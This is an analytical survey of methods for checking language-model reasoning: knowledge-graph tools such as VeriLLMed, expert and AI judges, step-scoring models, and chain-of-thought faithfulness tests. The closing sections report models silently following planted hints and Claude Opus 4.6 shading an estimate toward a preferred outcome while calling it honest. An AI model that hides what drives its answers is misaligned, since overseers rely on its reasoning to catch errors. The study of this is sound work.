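*CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a knowledge graph to examine how a model answers everyday questions. In one question, a man wants air conditioning and watches the game on Saturday. The correct location for the air conditioning is a house, but the model chose a movie theatre. The fact that houses have air conditioning isn't in the question, so a salience map can't highlight it.

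CommonsenseVIS takes commonsense facts from ConceptNet, which joins words by 36 types of relation, such as "used for" and "causes". It matches words and short phrases in the question to ConceptNet entries, then looks for paths of at most two links from those entries to the correct answer. It also scores each word in the question with SHAP, a salience method, and compares the high-scoring words with the ones it found in ConceptNet.

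For the air conditioning question, the model gave little weight to "watch the game", the phrase that points to a house. An analyst repeatedly changed what the man was watching, but the model kept choosing the movie theatre. The analyst concluded that the model associates watching with movies regardless of context. The edits are better evidence for this conclusion than the SHAP scores.

The system also estimates whether the model has learned a whole type of relation. Using correctly answered questions, it finds the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y, where X contains the model's vectors for the questions and Y contains its vectors for the answers. If XW is close to Y for questions about causes, for example, the model may have learned that relation. A poor fit is harder to interpret, because the model could have learned the relation in a way that no single matrix captures.

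Wang and colleagues tested the system on UnifiedQA, which answered 71.00% of 1,221 questions correctly. An outside expert in language processing judged that the ConceptNet paths covered the knowledge needed for 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions. But the benchmark's questions were written from ConceptNet entries, so coverage is likely to be lower for questions from other sources.

Ten people with experience building language models then used the system in sessions of about an hour. They rated it 4.6 out of 5 for understanding the model's performance and 4.4 for inferring its reasoning. As in the Errudite study, nobody did the same tasks with another tool or checked the findings.

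At least one finding is questionable. An analyst decided that the model didn't understand what causes emotions, partly because it said that releasing built-up energy leads to "exhaustion". The benchmark's answer was "wonderful", but exhaustion seems reasonable. The analyst used the system to change the model's weights so that it gave the benchmark's answers to this and similar questions. The model then got all the edited questions right, but its overall accuracy fell from 71.01% to 70.93%, a loss of one question. If the overall figure includes the edited questions, the edits introduced one more error than they fixed.

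UnifiedQA only picks an answer, so CommonsenseVIS has no written steps to check. CommonsenseVIS can suggest that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. But on the questions about emotions, the model gave weight to the relevant words and still chose the wrong answers, so agreement with the graph is not good evidence of sound reasoning.

### Two sets of paths for each diagnosis

VeriLLMed, which Xiang and colleagues published at the IEEE VIS conference in 2026, checks a model's reasoning steps against a knowledge graph. They tested it on 530 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. GPT-5-mini answered 81.5% correctly, leaving about 98 errors.

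The system processes each question in four stages.

1. Get the model's path. GPT-5-mini returns its diagnosis together with a structured path of medical terms joined by arrows, such as "pruritus → eczema". (Pruritus is the medical term for itching.)
2. Extract the evidence. A language model lists the diseases and symptoms in the question and the answer options.
3. Match the terms. Software finds the graph entry for each term from the first two stages.
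4. Build reference paths. Software finds the shortest routes through the graph from the symptoms and diseases in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model then removes routes that are irrelevant to the patient.

Xiang and colleagues ask for structured paths partly because ordinary written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A path written on request may not either. But unlike a text query, the structure lets software count differently worded versions of an inference together if they match the same two graph entries.

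Matching itself has three stages. The software first looks for an entry with exactly the same name. If there is none, it turns the term and the entries into vectors u and v and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The software accepts the closest entry if its score is at least 0.9. This threshold is high because many medical terms are similar without being equivalent, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes. If no entry scores 0.9, the software gives a language model the question and the closest candidates, and the model picks one of them.

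A language model chooses the match for the hardest terms, and the paper describes no option to reject all the candidates. A wrong match can make a sound step look wrong or hide a real error. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest letting users correct doubtful matches, but they don't report how many matches were right.

Another limitation is that the reference paths start from the answer key, so they show how the graph connects the evidence to a known diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis has to weigh several possibilities, and a longer path may be the medically important one.

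### Three kinds of error

VeriLLMed classifies errors by whether the knowledge graph has a path from one concept to another. Reach(u, v) is 1 if there is a path from u to v, and 0 otherwise. The correct diagnosis is y*, and the model's is ŷ.

| Error | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The model steps from A to B, and Reach(A, B) = 0 | The graph does not support the step |
| Branch | The model steps from A to B, Reach(A, y*) = 1 and Reach(B, y*) = 0 | The step leaves every route to the correct diagnosis |
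| Missing | M is in the reference paths but not the model's, Reach(M, y*) = 1 and Reach(M, ŷ) = 0 | The model omitted a concept that supports the correct diagnosis and not its own |

The branch condition gives the developer a specific place to look in most wrong paths. If a path begins at a concept that can reach the correct diagnosis and ends at one that can't, some step between them must meet the condition. The condition relies on hindsight, so a branch error doesn't mean that the step was unreasonable given what the model had considered so far.

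Xiang and colleagues write that a branch error also requires a valid route from A to B, but their formula omits this requirement. Under the formula, one step can count as both a relation error and a branch error.

VeriLLMed's missing errors are meant to catch omissions. A concept counts as missing only if it can reach the correct diagnosis but not the model's diagnosis. Every concept on a reference path meets the first condition by construction, so in practice a missing error depends on the second. When the model's diagnosis is correct, the two conditions contradict each other and no missing error is possible. The definitions still allow VeriLLMed to flag a bad path behind a correct answer as a relation or branch error.

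### An invented example with four concepts

The following example is invented, and the calculation applies the paper's formulas to a case that Xiang and colleagues don't discuss. A patient has pruritus and fatigue. The correct diagnosis is primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease that can cause both. The graph has three links:

- pruritus → eczema
- pruritus → cholangitis
- fatigue → cholangitis

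The model writes "pruritus → eczema" and diagnoses eczema. The reference paths are "pruritus → cholangitis" and "fatigue → cholangitis".

Suppose first that each link works only in the direction shown. There is no relation error, because the graph links pruritus to eczema. There is a branch error, because pruritus can reach cholangitis and eczema can't. Fatigue is a missing error, since it can reach cholangitis but not eczema. (The correct diagnosis is also absent from the model's path. It would count as a second missing error if a concept can reach itself, which the definition leaves unclear.)

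This explains the mistake well. The model made a plausible step from itching to eczema but did not use the symptom that would have distinguished the two diseases.

However, Xiang and colleagues treat links between diseases and symptoms as two-way. Eczema can then reach cholangitis through pruritus, so the "branch" error disappears. Fatigue can reach eczema through cholangitis and then pruritus, so the "missing" error disappears too. All four concepts can now reach one another, so no reasoning path between them could produce any error.

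Limiting route length would change this, but the paper's definition of Reach has no such limit. The table shows how much the result depends on one.

| Rule for links | Branch error at eczema | Fatigue missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way, any length | No | No |
| Two-way, at most three links | No | No |
| Two-way, at most two links | No | Yes |
| Two-way, one link | Yes | Yes |

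A limit of one link works here but would be too strict in a real graph, because it would flag any step that skips an intermediate concept. A better solution would be to let links between symptoms and diseases run only from symptom to disease, as a diagnosis usually does. VeriLLMed's graph stores them from disease to symptom, which may be why Xiang and colleagues made them two-way.

### Missing links in the medical graph

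VeriLLMed found errors in real cases, so either the software uses a limit that the paper doesn't mention, or many concepts in the graph have no route between them. The second is at least partly true.

The graph is iBKH, which Su, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical discovery through the integrative biomedical knowledge hub (iBKH)*, assembled from 18 sources. It has more than two million entries, mostly molecules. VeriLLMed mainly uses its 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. Su and colleagues list three types of link among these:

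- 3,357 links between a disease and a symptom
- 10,529 links between a disease and a broader category of disease
- 543 links between diseases that resemble each other

Even if every symptom link belonged to a different disease, 15,879 diseases (83%) would have no symptom linked directly to them. Some could still be reached through a broader category, but many could not. Joining 20,597 concepts into one network takes at least 20,596 links, and the graph has only 14,429 of these three types, so it must consist of at least 6,168 separate pieces. The formula counts any step between two pieces as a relation error, even if every physician would accept it.

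The symptom links may cover far fewer diseases than these totals allow. One of their listed sources, Hetionet, is an earlier graph that includes only 137 diseases, according to *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights*. Su and colleagues acknowledge that iBKH is incomplete and may lack detail on particular diseases.

Other collections have many more symptom links than iBKH. *KDGene*, a study on predicting which genes are involved in a disease, uses a graph with about as many diseases and 55 times as many symptom links. *The multiplex network of human diseases* draws on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of physical abnormalities.

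| Source | Diseases | Disease–symptom links | Links per disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBKH | 19,236 | 3,357 | 0.2 |
| *KDGene* | 22,697 | 184,831 | 8.1 |
| *The multiplex network of human diseases* | 6,662 | 100,281 | 15.1 |

Adding links like these would remove many false errors. With two-way links and no limit on route length, it would also remove most of the true errors, because almost every concept could then reach every other. A developer would also have to make the links one-way or limit the length of the routes.

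### Fever and infections

The paper describes how two analysts used VeriLLMed's displays to arrive at a change in the prompt. The first analyst selected missing errors and looked at a map of the knowledge graph. The map places concepts with similar connections close together and uses shading to show where errors are concentrated. In one heavily shaded region, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 81.5% overall. When the analyst hid concepts with fewer than five missing errors, fever stood out.

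A flow diagram then compared the wrong diagnoses in these cases with the correct ones, with wider bands representing more cases. A language model had sorted the diagnoses into broad groups and written a short summary of the difference, so that a developer without medical training could follow the comparison. The wrong diagnoses were mostly infections, while the correct ones were more often immune or allergic diseases, or diseases of a particular organ.

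VeriLLMed can expand such a finding by retrieving other errors with the same wrong concept or the same correct one. The retrieved errors involved abdominal pain and headache, which are also common symptoms with many possible causes. After reading individual cases, the analyst concluded that GPT-5-mini tends to diagnose an infection from such symptoms without combining them with the other evidence.

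That conclusion is plausible, but the errors behind it are strange. Fever counts as missing only if the graph has no route from fever to the disease that the model chose. Most of those diseases were infections, and fever is one of the most common signs of infection. A physician would hardly agree that the model should have used fever as evidence against an infection, so the graph most likely lacks the relevant links.

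The pattern could still be real. Someone could check for it without a graph by taking every question that mentions fever and comparing the type of disease the model chose with the correct type. Like an Errudite query, this would include questions the model answered correctly, whereas VeriLLMed's map counts only errors, which accumulate around any common symptom.

### Itching and skin diseases

The second analyst selected relation errors, which were most common for pruritus. GPT-5-mini's paths often led from pruritus to skin disorders and infections, while the reference paths led to chronic diseases of other organs and autoimmune diseases that affect the whole body. The analyst concluded that the model gives too much weight to the skin and too little to internal causes of itching.

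Here, too, the flagged steps are often medically sound. Itching (pruritus) is a typical symptom of skin disease, so "pruritus → skin disease" should rarely count as an unsupported step. If the model chose the wrong disease, a branch error would describe the mistake better. The analyst also noted that these skin conditions lie far from pruritus on the map, but the map's layout comes from the same links, so the distance doesn't confirm that the step is wrong.

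Both cases also show a limit of checking one pair of concepts at a time. A graph can show that itching occurs in eczema and in liver disease, but the diagnosis depends on itching together with fatigue, age and test results. iBKH's disease–symptom links don't record how common a symptom is in each disease or which combinations matter.

### What the accuracy gains show

Each analyst then took a few worked examples from questions outside the 530 and added them to GPT-5-mini's prompt. For fever, the examples had common symptoms, an infection or inflammatory disease among the options, and a noninfectious disease as the correct answer. For pruritus, the examples had skin symptoms, but the correct answer was a disease elsewhere in the body.

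| Prompt | Accuracy | Approximate correct answers out of 530 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 432 | – |
| With fever examples | 84.3% | 447 | 15 |
| With pruritus examples | 85.5% | 453 | 21 |

All eight wrong answers in the fever pattern became correct. Even if each question had a 50% chance of being answered correctly on an unchanged rerun, the chance of getting all eight right would be only 1 in 256. The examples therefore probably helped with those questions, unless the analyst tried several sets of examples and reported the best one.

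It is less clear why the added examples helped. They could have taught GPT-5-mini to combine symptoms more carefully, or only to avoid choosing an infection when the options include one. Either would fix its answers to the eight questions, because the correct answers were all noninfectious. A developer could tell the difference by testing the model on cases of feverish patients who do have an infection. If it had learned only to avoid infections, it would do worse on these cases.

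The overall gain is harder to interpret. The fever pattern accounts for eight of the 15 additional correct answers, so a net gain of about seven came from other questions. This may be because worked examples help the model with exam questions in general, or because its answers vary from run to run. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from right to wrong. A net gain of 15 could mean that 15 answers improved and none got worse, which chance would explain poorly, or that 40 improved and 25 got worse, which could well be due to chance. For pruritus, they report that the matching cases became correct but don't say how many there were.

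The analysts also used the same 530 questions to find the patterns and to measure the improvement. They started from questions the model had got wrong, and it would probably answer some of those correctly on a second attempt anyway. Both analysts had taken part throughout the design of VeriLLMed, so they knew the displays much better than a new user would.

Xiang and colleagues describe the two cases as walkthroughs rather than controlled studies, and the prompt changes as tests of whether a finding could lead to a plausible improvement. The results are good enough for that purpose, but they do not show that VeriLLMed finds better patterns than a developer could find by reading the 98 wrong answers, which would probably take less than a day.

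A fairer test would divide the questions in half. Developers would look for patterns in one half, using either VeriLLMed or a plain table of questions and answers, and write examples for the prompt. The researchers would then measure accuracy on the other half, running each prompt several times. They would also test a prompt with the same number of randomly chosen examples. If that prompt also raised accuracy by three points, the patterns would have contributed nothing to the gain.

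### Six interviews

Xiang and colleagues also interviewed six people who had not helped design the system. Two were associate professors who work on medical AI, and the others were students with two to four years of relevant experience. Each had 10 minutes to explore VeriLLMed and 20 minutes to complete five tasks.

All six said it suited the way they debug reasoning better than their existing methods, which were mostly reading wrong answers one at a time. They most often singled out the diagram that compares wrong and correct diagnoses. Two said it was especially helpful to have medical knowledge available while inspecting errors.

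Two participants said that developers might not understand some of the medical terms on the screen, which is a serious problem for a tool meant for people without medical training. One had trouble finding concepts when the display was crowded, and another wanted a better tutorial. Three wanted the graph to cover more, such as surgical procedures.

The paper doesn't describe any of the six as a physician or report how many of their findings were correct, so the interviews can't show whether the flagged errors were real.

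### Moving the method to another field

Xiang and colleagues argue that the same approach could work wherever a model's output can be divided into structured steps that can be compared with an outside source. For questions about social situations, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest replacing ConceptNet with ATOMIC, a graph of the causes and effects of everyday events.

VeriLLMed also needs a correct answer for every case, because the reference paths lead to that answer and the definitions of branch and missing errors refer to it. It can therefore help a developer study a benchmark, but it can't check a diagnosis for a new patient whose disease is unknown. Only the relation check would still work, and missing links affect that check most directly.

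The links must also stand for valid inferences. A legal graph might link a statute to every judgment that cites it, including judgments that hold the statute doesn't apply. A path through such a graph would show that two cases are related but wouldn't support any conclusion about either. Before relying on a graph, a developer could repeat Wang and colleagues' coverage check by asking a specialist to look at 100 cases. The specialist could also check 100 flagged steps to see how many are really wrong.

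Combining a graph with written sources could make missing links less of a problem. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's medical answer into individual claims and estimates the support for each one from both a graph and the documents the model retrieved. A textbook or an article could still support a step that the graph doesn't cover.

Some reasoning doesn't fit a graph of diseases and symptoms. In the blood-test trace, the mistake was a wrong threshold for the delta ratio. A link between "delta ratio" and "metabolic alkalosis" would make the faulty step look valid, because the link doesn't contain a threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest adding arithmetic and logical operations to what a graph can represent. For this trace, someone would have to enter the correct threshold as a rule, and the software would have to read the ratio from the trace and apply the rule.

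## Experts and AI judges as sources of specialist judgement

Textbooks state the delta ratio's threshold, so a physician could enter it as a rule in a minute. Other steps, such as deciding whether a patient should have surgery now or a scan first, need a judgement that no simple rule settles. A developer who can't make that judgement has to get it from specialists or from an AI model standing in for them, though in a few fields a program can check the step exactly.

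### What experts find and how long it takes

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains sound and flawed solutions in several fields. For one dataset, specialists read 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and marked each sentence that was illogical, untrue or misleading. The specialists were six US lawyers for the legal questions (three per subject), two clinicians for surgery, and two experienced speakers of Lojban, a constructed language.

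| Field | Sentences | Flawed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 39% | 17% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 36% | 23% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 25% | 20% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 57% | 16% |

A sentence counted as flawed if at least two of the three lawyers marked it, and as disputed if only one did. The lawyers therefore disagreed more often than the table suggests, because some of the sentences counted as flawed were marked by only two of them. The flaw rates are high by design because the models had to argue for both possible answers to every question, so half the arguments defended the wrong one.

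For another dataset, two clinicians each assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which it had got wrong. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, or roughly 300 hours in total. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer, because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong, or whether British and American practice differed.

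They also compared experts' verdicts with the final labels:

| Material | Judge | Flawed items caught | Same fault named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | One lawyer | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 85% |
| Hard medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% | 34% |

The lawyer usually recognised a bad sentence but often gave a different reason from the one in the reference. An AI model decided whether two reasons matched, so some of these mismatches may be its mistakes. The results for law and surgery leave out the disputed sentences, which are probably the hardest. One expert is therefore a reasonable source for locating errors but a weaker one for explaining them.

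Flaws in an argument are harder to explain when its conclusion is right. Programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked and explained the flaws in the arguments. Their explanations matched the reference 60% of the time when the argument's conclusion about the code was wrong, but only 26% of the time when it was right.

*MedPRMBench* is much larger. Its 86 physicians reviewed about 15,000 candidate questions, along with reasoning in which AI models had planted 14 kinds of error, from invented test results to missing safety checks. The physicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 out of 1. But the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. Removing cases where physicians and models disagree probably makes AI judges look better on the rest.

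Planted errors also differ from the ones models make on their own. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports 93 errors in 1,008 evaluations of clinical reasoning by 17 models. The most common were ending the search for information too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and sticking to a first impression. The models rarely invented information. A reader who checks a trace containing one of these common errors sentence by sentence might find nothing false.

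### Training a model to score steps

A step-scoring model, usually called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step in a trace is correct. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained one for medicine in four stages.

1. Generate. A language model writes 16 traces for each of about 11,700 questions.
2. Retrieve. Software finds relevant passages in medical guidelines and literature.
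3. Label. A large model reads the question, the passages, the trace and the correct answer, and marks each step right or wrong.
4. Train. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, learns to predict these marks without seeing the correct answer.

For a step with label y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and predicted probability r, the training penalty is:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Step 3 of the blood-test trace is wrong, so y = 0. The loss is 2.30 if the model gives the step a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 0.22 if it gives a probability of 0.2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all steps.

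The trained model gives a whole trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the four steps of the blood-test trace received 0.97, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.30, the trace would score 0.20. An average would give 0.61 and partly hide the error. When a model has written many traces for one question, software can add up the scores of the traces that share an answer and choose the answer with the highest total.

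An older way of labelling steps needs no medical knowledge. A model continues the trace several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. On a hard question, most continuations fail, so sound early steps get low labels. False steps can also get high labels. If the blood-test question asked only about a high-gap acidosis, continuations from step 3 would still answer yes, and the false step would look correct.

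Yun and colleagues compared both kinds of label with experts' verdicts on 180 steps. On easy questions, the correlation with the experts was 0.74 for the large model's labels and 0.64 for the older method's. On hard questions, it was 0.71 and 0.34. The whole training set cost less than $20. But the 180 steps came from only six questions. The large model had also seen the correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show how well the trained model judges steps without them.

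Gains in final accuracy are weak evidence of good step judgements. Yun and colleagues had Meerkat-8B, a small medical model, write 64 traces for each MedQA question. On average, 66.7% of the traces reached the correct answer. A simple majority vote raised accuracy to 76.0%, and a vote weighted by Med-PRM's step scores raised it to 80.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from simple majority voting, which needs no step scores.

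### How often AI judges agree with experts

On *MedPRMBench*, Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also flagged many correct ones. Its overall score, the average of its F1 scores for wrong and correct steps, was 56.1%. A general model with a suitable prompt can get a higher overall score. GPT-5.4, the best of 20 tested, caught 79.0% of wrong steps and scored 75.4% overall.

A high catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones. In a ten-step trace with three errors, it would flag two or three of the errors and about six of the seven correct steps.

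A small Qwen model trained on the benchmark's own examples scored 86.6%. It located the first wrong step exactly in 89.0% of the faulty traces and raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the sound ones. Its training and test errors came from the same process, so it would probably do worse on natural errors. Its detection rate also varied by error type. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of errors involving missed safety checks and 53.4% of those involving missing prerequisites.

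AI judges can also accept too much. For *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two physicians labelled 305 segments of a small model's reasoning about what to do next in 40 real cases. AI judges flagged only 4–41% of the segments the physicians considered problematic, though they did well on olympiad mathematics. The physicians' category included hedged and partly true statements, which a judge might reasonably accept, and several of the judges were smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini. Even so, a developer relying on these judges would miss most of the segments the physicians flagged.

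Kohli and colleagues got more reliable results by asking models the narrower question of whether earlier segments support a later one. A search program then traces each claim back to the facts of the case. This can expose unsupported claims, but it doesn't check facts, so everything that follows from a false premise can still pass.

Results are better for medical calculations. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) found that an AI checker agreed with experts more often than non-experts did. For steps in these calculations, a developer without medical training is probably better off trusting the AI checker than their own reading.

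There is less evidence for law. In *FindTheFlaws*, the early-2025 models were about as good as the lawyer at recognising flawed sentences. Claude models were the best at naming the fault, while OpenAI's o3-mini did badly. There were only ten legal questions, all adapted from a bar exam guide, so these results may not apply to real disputes.

An AI judge can detect errors well and still often fail to pick the output that experts prefer. Wang (2025) trained a step-scoring model for clinical notes that distinguished correct notes from notes containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but it picked the note that physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time.

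### When expert opinion is the only standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The models judge whole proposals rather than steps in a trace, but the test is still relevant because, as with some clinical decisions, there is no answer key to settle a disagreement.

The researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion and rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had a simple cause, such as one person misreading the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only fairly clear cases, which were pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs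 was 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

The test may understate what people and models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote out little reasoning and could not search the web.

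A model that disagrees with experts may still be right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of the experiments they designed on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, reaching the same result with less than half as much computing. Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, but outcomes, where available, are a better standard than preferences.

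### Steps that a program can settle

Mathematics has a stricter standard than expert agreement. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Once someone has written a step in the checker's language, experts don't have to judge whether it is valid.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question. Suppose a carnival booth takes in $80 and pays $105 in costs, and someone states the problem in Lean using natural numbers, which can't be negative. Lean defines 80 − 105 as 0 for natural numbers, so it would correctly accept a proof that the result is 0, even though the booth lost $25.

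Contradictory assumptions are another risk, because any conclusion follows from them. The translation can also repair a gap in the original trace without anyone noticing, so that the checker accepts an argument the model never made. ReasonDiag's logic check depends on translation in the same way. Looking for these problems takes much less work than checking a whole proof by hand, since a mathematician can often read the statement and its definitions in a few minutes. But a checker can't test whether a plan was sensible, so it would also pass the solution about eggs.

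Parts of medicine have rules that software can apply. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules to check a model's steps in assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with published criteria and decision paths. Training with these checks produced F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than training that rewarded only verified final answers. The rules can be used to check whether an overall rating follows from the answers to individual questions, but some of those answers, such as whether missing data could have distorted a study's result, still need judgement.

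### Choosing a source and displaying its verdict

The best source therefore depends on the step.

| Kind of step | Suitable source | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or formal proof | A program | Whether it answers the question asked |
| Published threshold or decision rule | Software, using a rule that a specialist has approved | Whether the rule fits this case |
| Factual claim | An AI judge with retrieved documents, and experts for a sample | Whether the source is reliable and relevant |
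| Weighing conflicting evidence | At least two specialists | Which reasons to accept when they differ |
| Missing step | A specialist with a checklist | Whether the omission matters |

Combining AI judges with experts saves expert time. For *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, an AI model labelled about 10,000 steps for factual errors. Reviewers then checked every trace with a wrong final answer against medical references, but only about 400 steps from traces with correct answers. This is a sensible use of limited time, though a developer looking for errors behind correct answers would want more of those steps checked.

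A non-specialist can't safely rely on a verdict of "wrong" without seeing the evidence for it. For step 3 of the blood-test trace, the interface should show the passage that gives the threshold as 2. A developer who knows no medicine can then see that 1.33 is below the threshold, but may still need a physician to confirm that the passage applies to this patient.

The interface should also show disagreement. In surgery, the two reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the sentences, which a majority label would hide. Showing each reviewer's reason helps, because a misreading is easier to correct than a real difference in medical opinion. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple way to collect these reasons. Two physicians compared 12 pairs of traces side by side in an interface that let them highlight sentences and name the errors.

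What reviewers know about a model may also affect their verdicts. Partway through the medical exam study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. Agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58% for the clinician who reviewed the whole set. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the other clinicians' agreement rates did not change and the questions before and after the disclosure were different. Still, the interface should record what each judge had seen, including whether they had been shown the correct answer.

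An AI judge's score of 0.20 doesn't mean an 80% chance that a step is wrong unless someone has compared such scores with experts' verdicts. It would be more useful for a tool to show how often experts confirmed similar flags on the same kind of step, and how many errors the judge missed. The tool should label unflagged steps "no error found" rather than "correct", especially when the likely fault is an omission.

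## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A physician can confirm that step 3 of the blood-test trace is wrong, but that doesn't show that step 3 caused the wrong diagnosis. The model may have produced the diagnosis first and then written steps to fit it. Even if a trace has no errors, the model may have reached its answer in a way the trace doesn't show.

### Faithfulness and correctness

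A trace is correct if its steps are true and follow from one another. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the dosing example, where the 154-pound patient needs 280 milligrams a day, suppose the prompt sometimes includes a note suggesting a daily total.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | The model divides by 2.2, writes "70 kilograms" and uses it to get 280 | The model copies 280 from the note, then writes the correct conversion |
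| A wrong step | The model divides by 2, writes "77 kilograms" and uses it to get 308 | The model copies 308 from the note, then writes "77 kilograms" to match |

The two traces in each row can be identical, so reading them may not reveal which repair a model needs. Practice with units would help the model that divides by 2 but would do little for the one that copies the note.

Monitorability is whether a reader or a program can detect some behaviour from the trace, and it is separate from faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for either property doesn't establish the other. In one of its tests, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test didn't show that the trace helped.

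### Planting a hint

A common way to measure faithfulness is to ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, researchers check whether its written steps mention the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often followed hints without mentioning them, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts. The 2026 paper's own tests of open-weight models found cases where the trace mentioned a hint and the visible answer didn't, but almost none where the answer mentioned a hint and the trace didn't.

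Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, provide more recent figures for eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four earlier attempts. The simple hint was a tag beside the question that contained a wrong answer. The complex hint required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after division by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26 and a remainder of 2, which points to option C. The score for each model was:

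undisclosed following = share of hinted answers given without mentioning the hint − share of the same answers given when there was no hint

For example, a model that silently gave the hinted answer to 24 of 60 questions, and gave it to 3 of 60 without a hint, would score 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

For simple hints, scores ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, most models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model can easily leave out an influence that takes no work to use, but has to write down a calculation that it can't do without written steps.

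GPT-5.5's high score calls for some caution. Dhoot and colleagues don't say whether they read full traces or summaries. OpenAI normally provides only summaries, which may have left out some of GPT-5.5's mentions of hints. Another language model decided whether each trace mentioned the hint, and such judgements vary too much for small differences between models to mean much. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic classifiers rated the same traces 69.7% and 82.6% faithful.

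Training can make a model follow hints less often but also leave more of the hints it follows unmentioned. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive published versions of OLMo 3. After training on example answers, the model followed 19% of simple hints and left 43% of those unmentioned, after a correction for chance. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and openly chose the hinted answer anyway. After further training on preferences, it followed only 15% but left 57% of those unmentioned. It tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own, like the model in the bottom right of the table.

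### Influences that nobody planted

Researchers learn less from hint tests when models ignore the hints. If a model follows only 3 of 60 hints, they have only three traces to judge. According to *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported hint tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found that Claude 4 used hints much less often, and then stopped reporting the tests.

Betley and colleagues instead looked for the influence of a model's own preferences. In one task, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the two causes and compared the estimates.

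In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, below the 40 million needed for the good donation. It repeatedly described its estimate as honest along the way. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

A fact checker would find little to flag in Claude's trace, because each revision used a plausible number of spots per giraffe. The bias is clear only across many runs, and Betley and colleagues can't tell whether any single run was biased. For closed models, they mostly read summaries of the traces, though they checked full Claude traces on some tasks.

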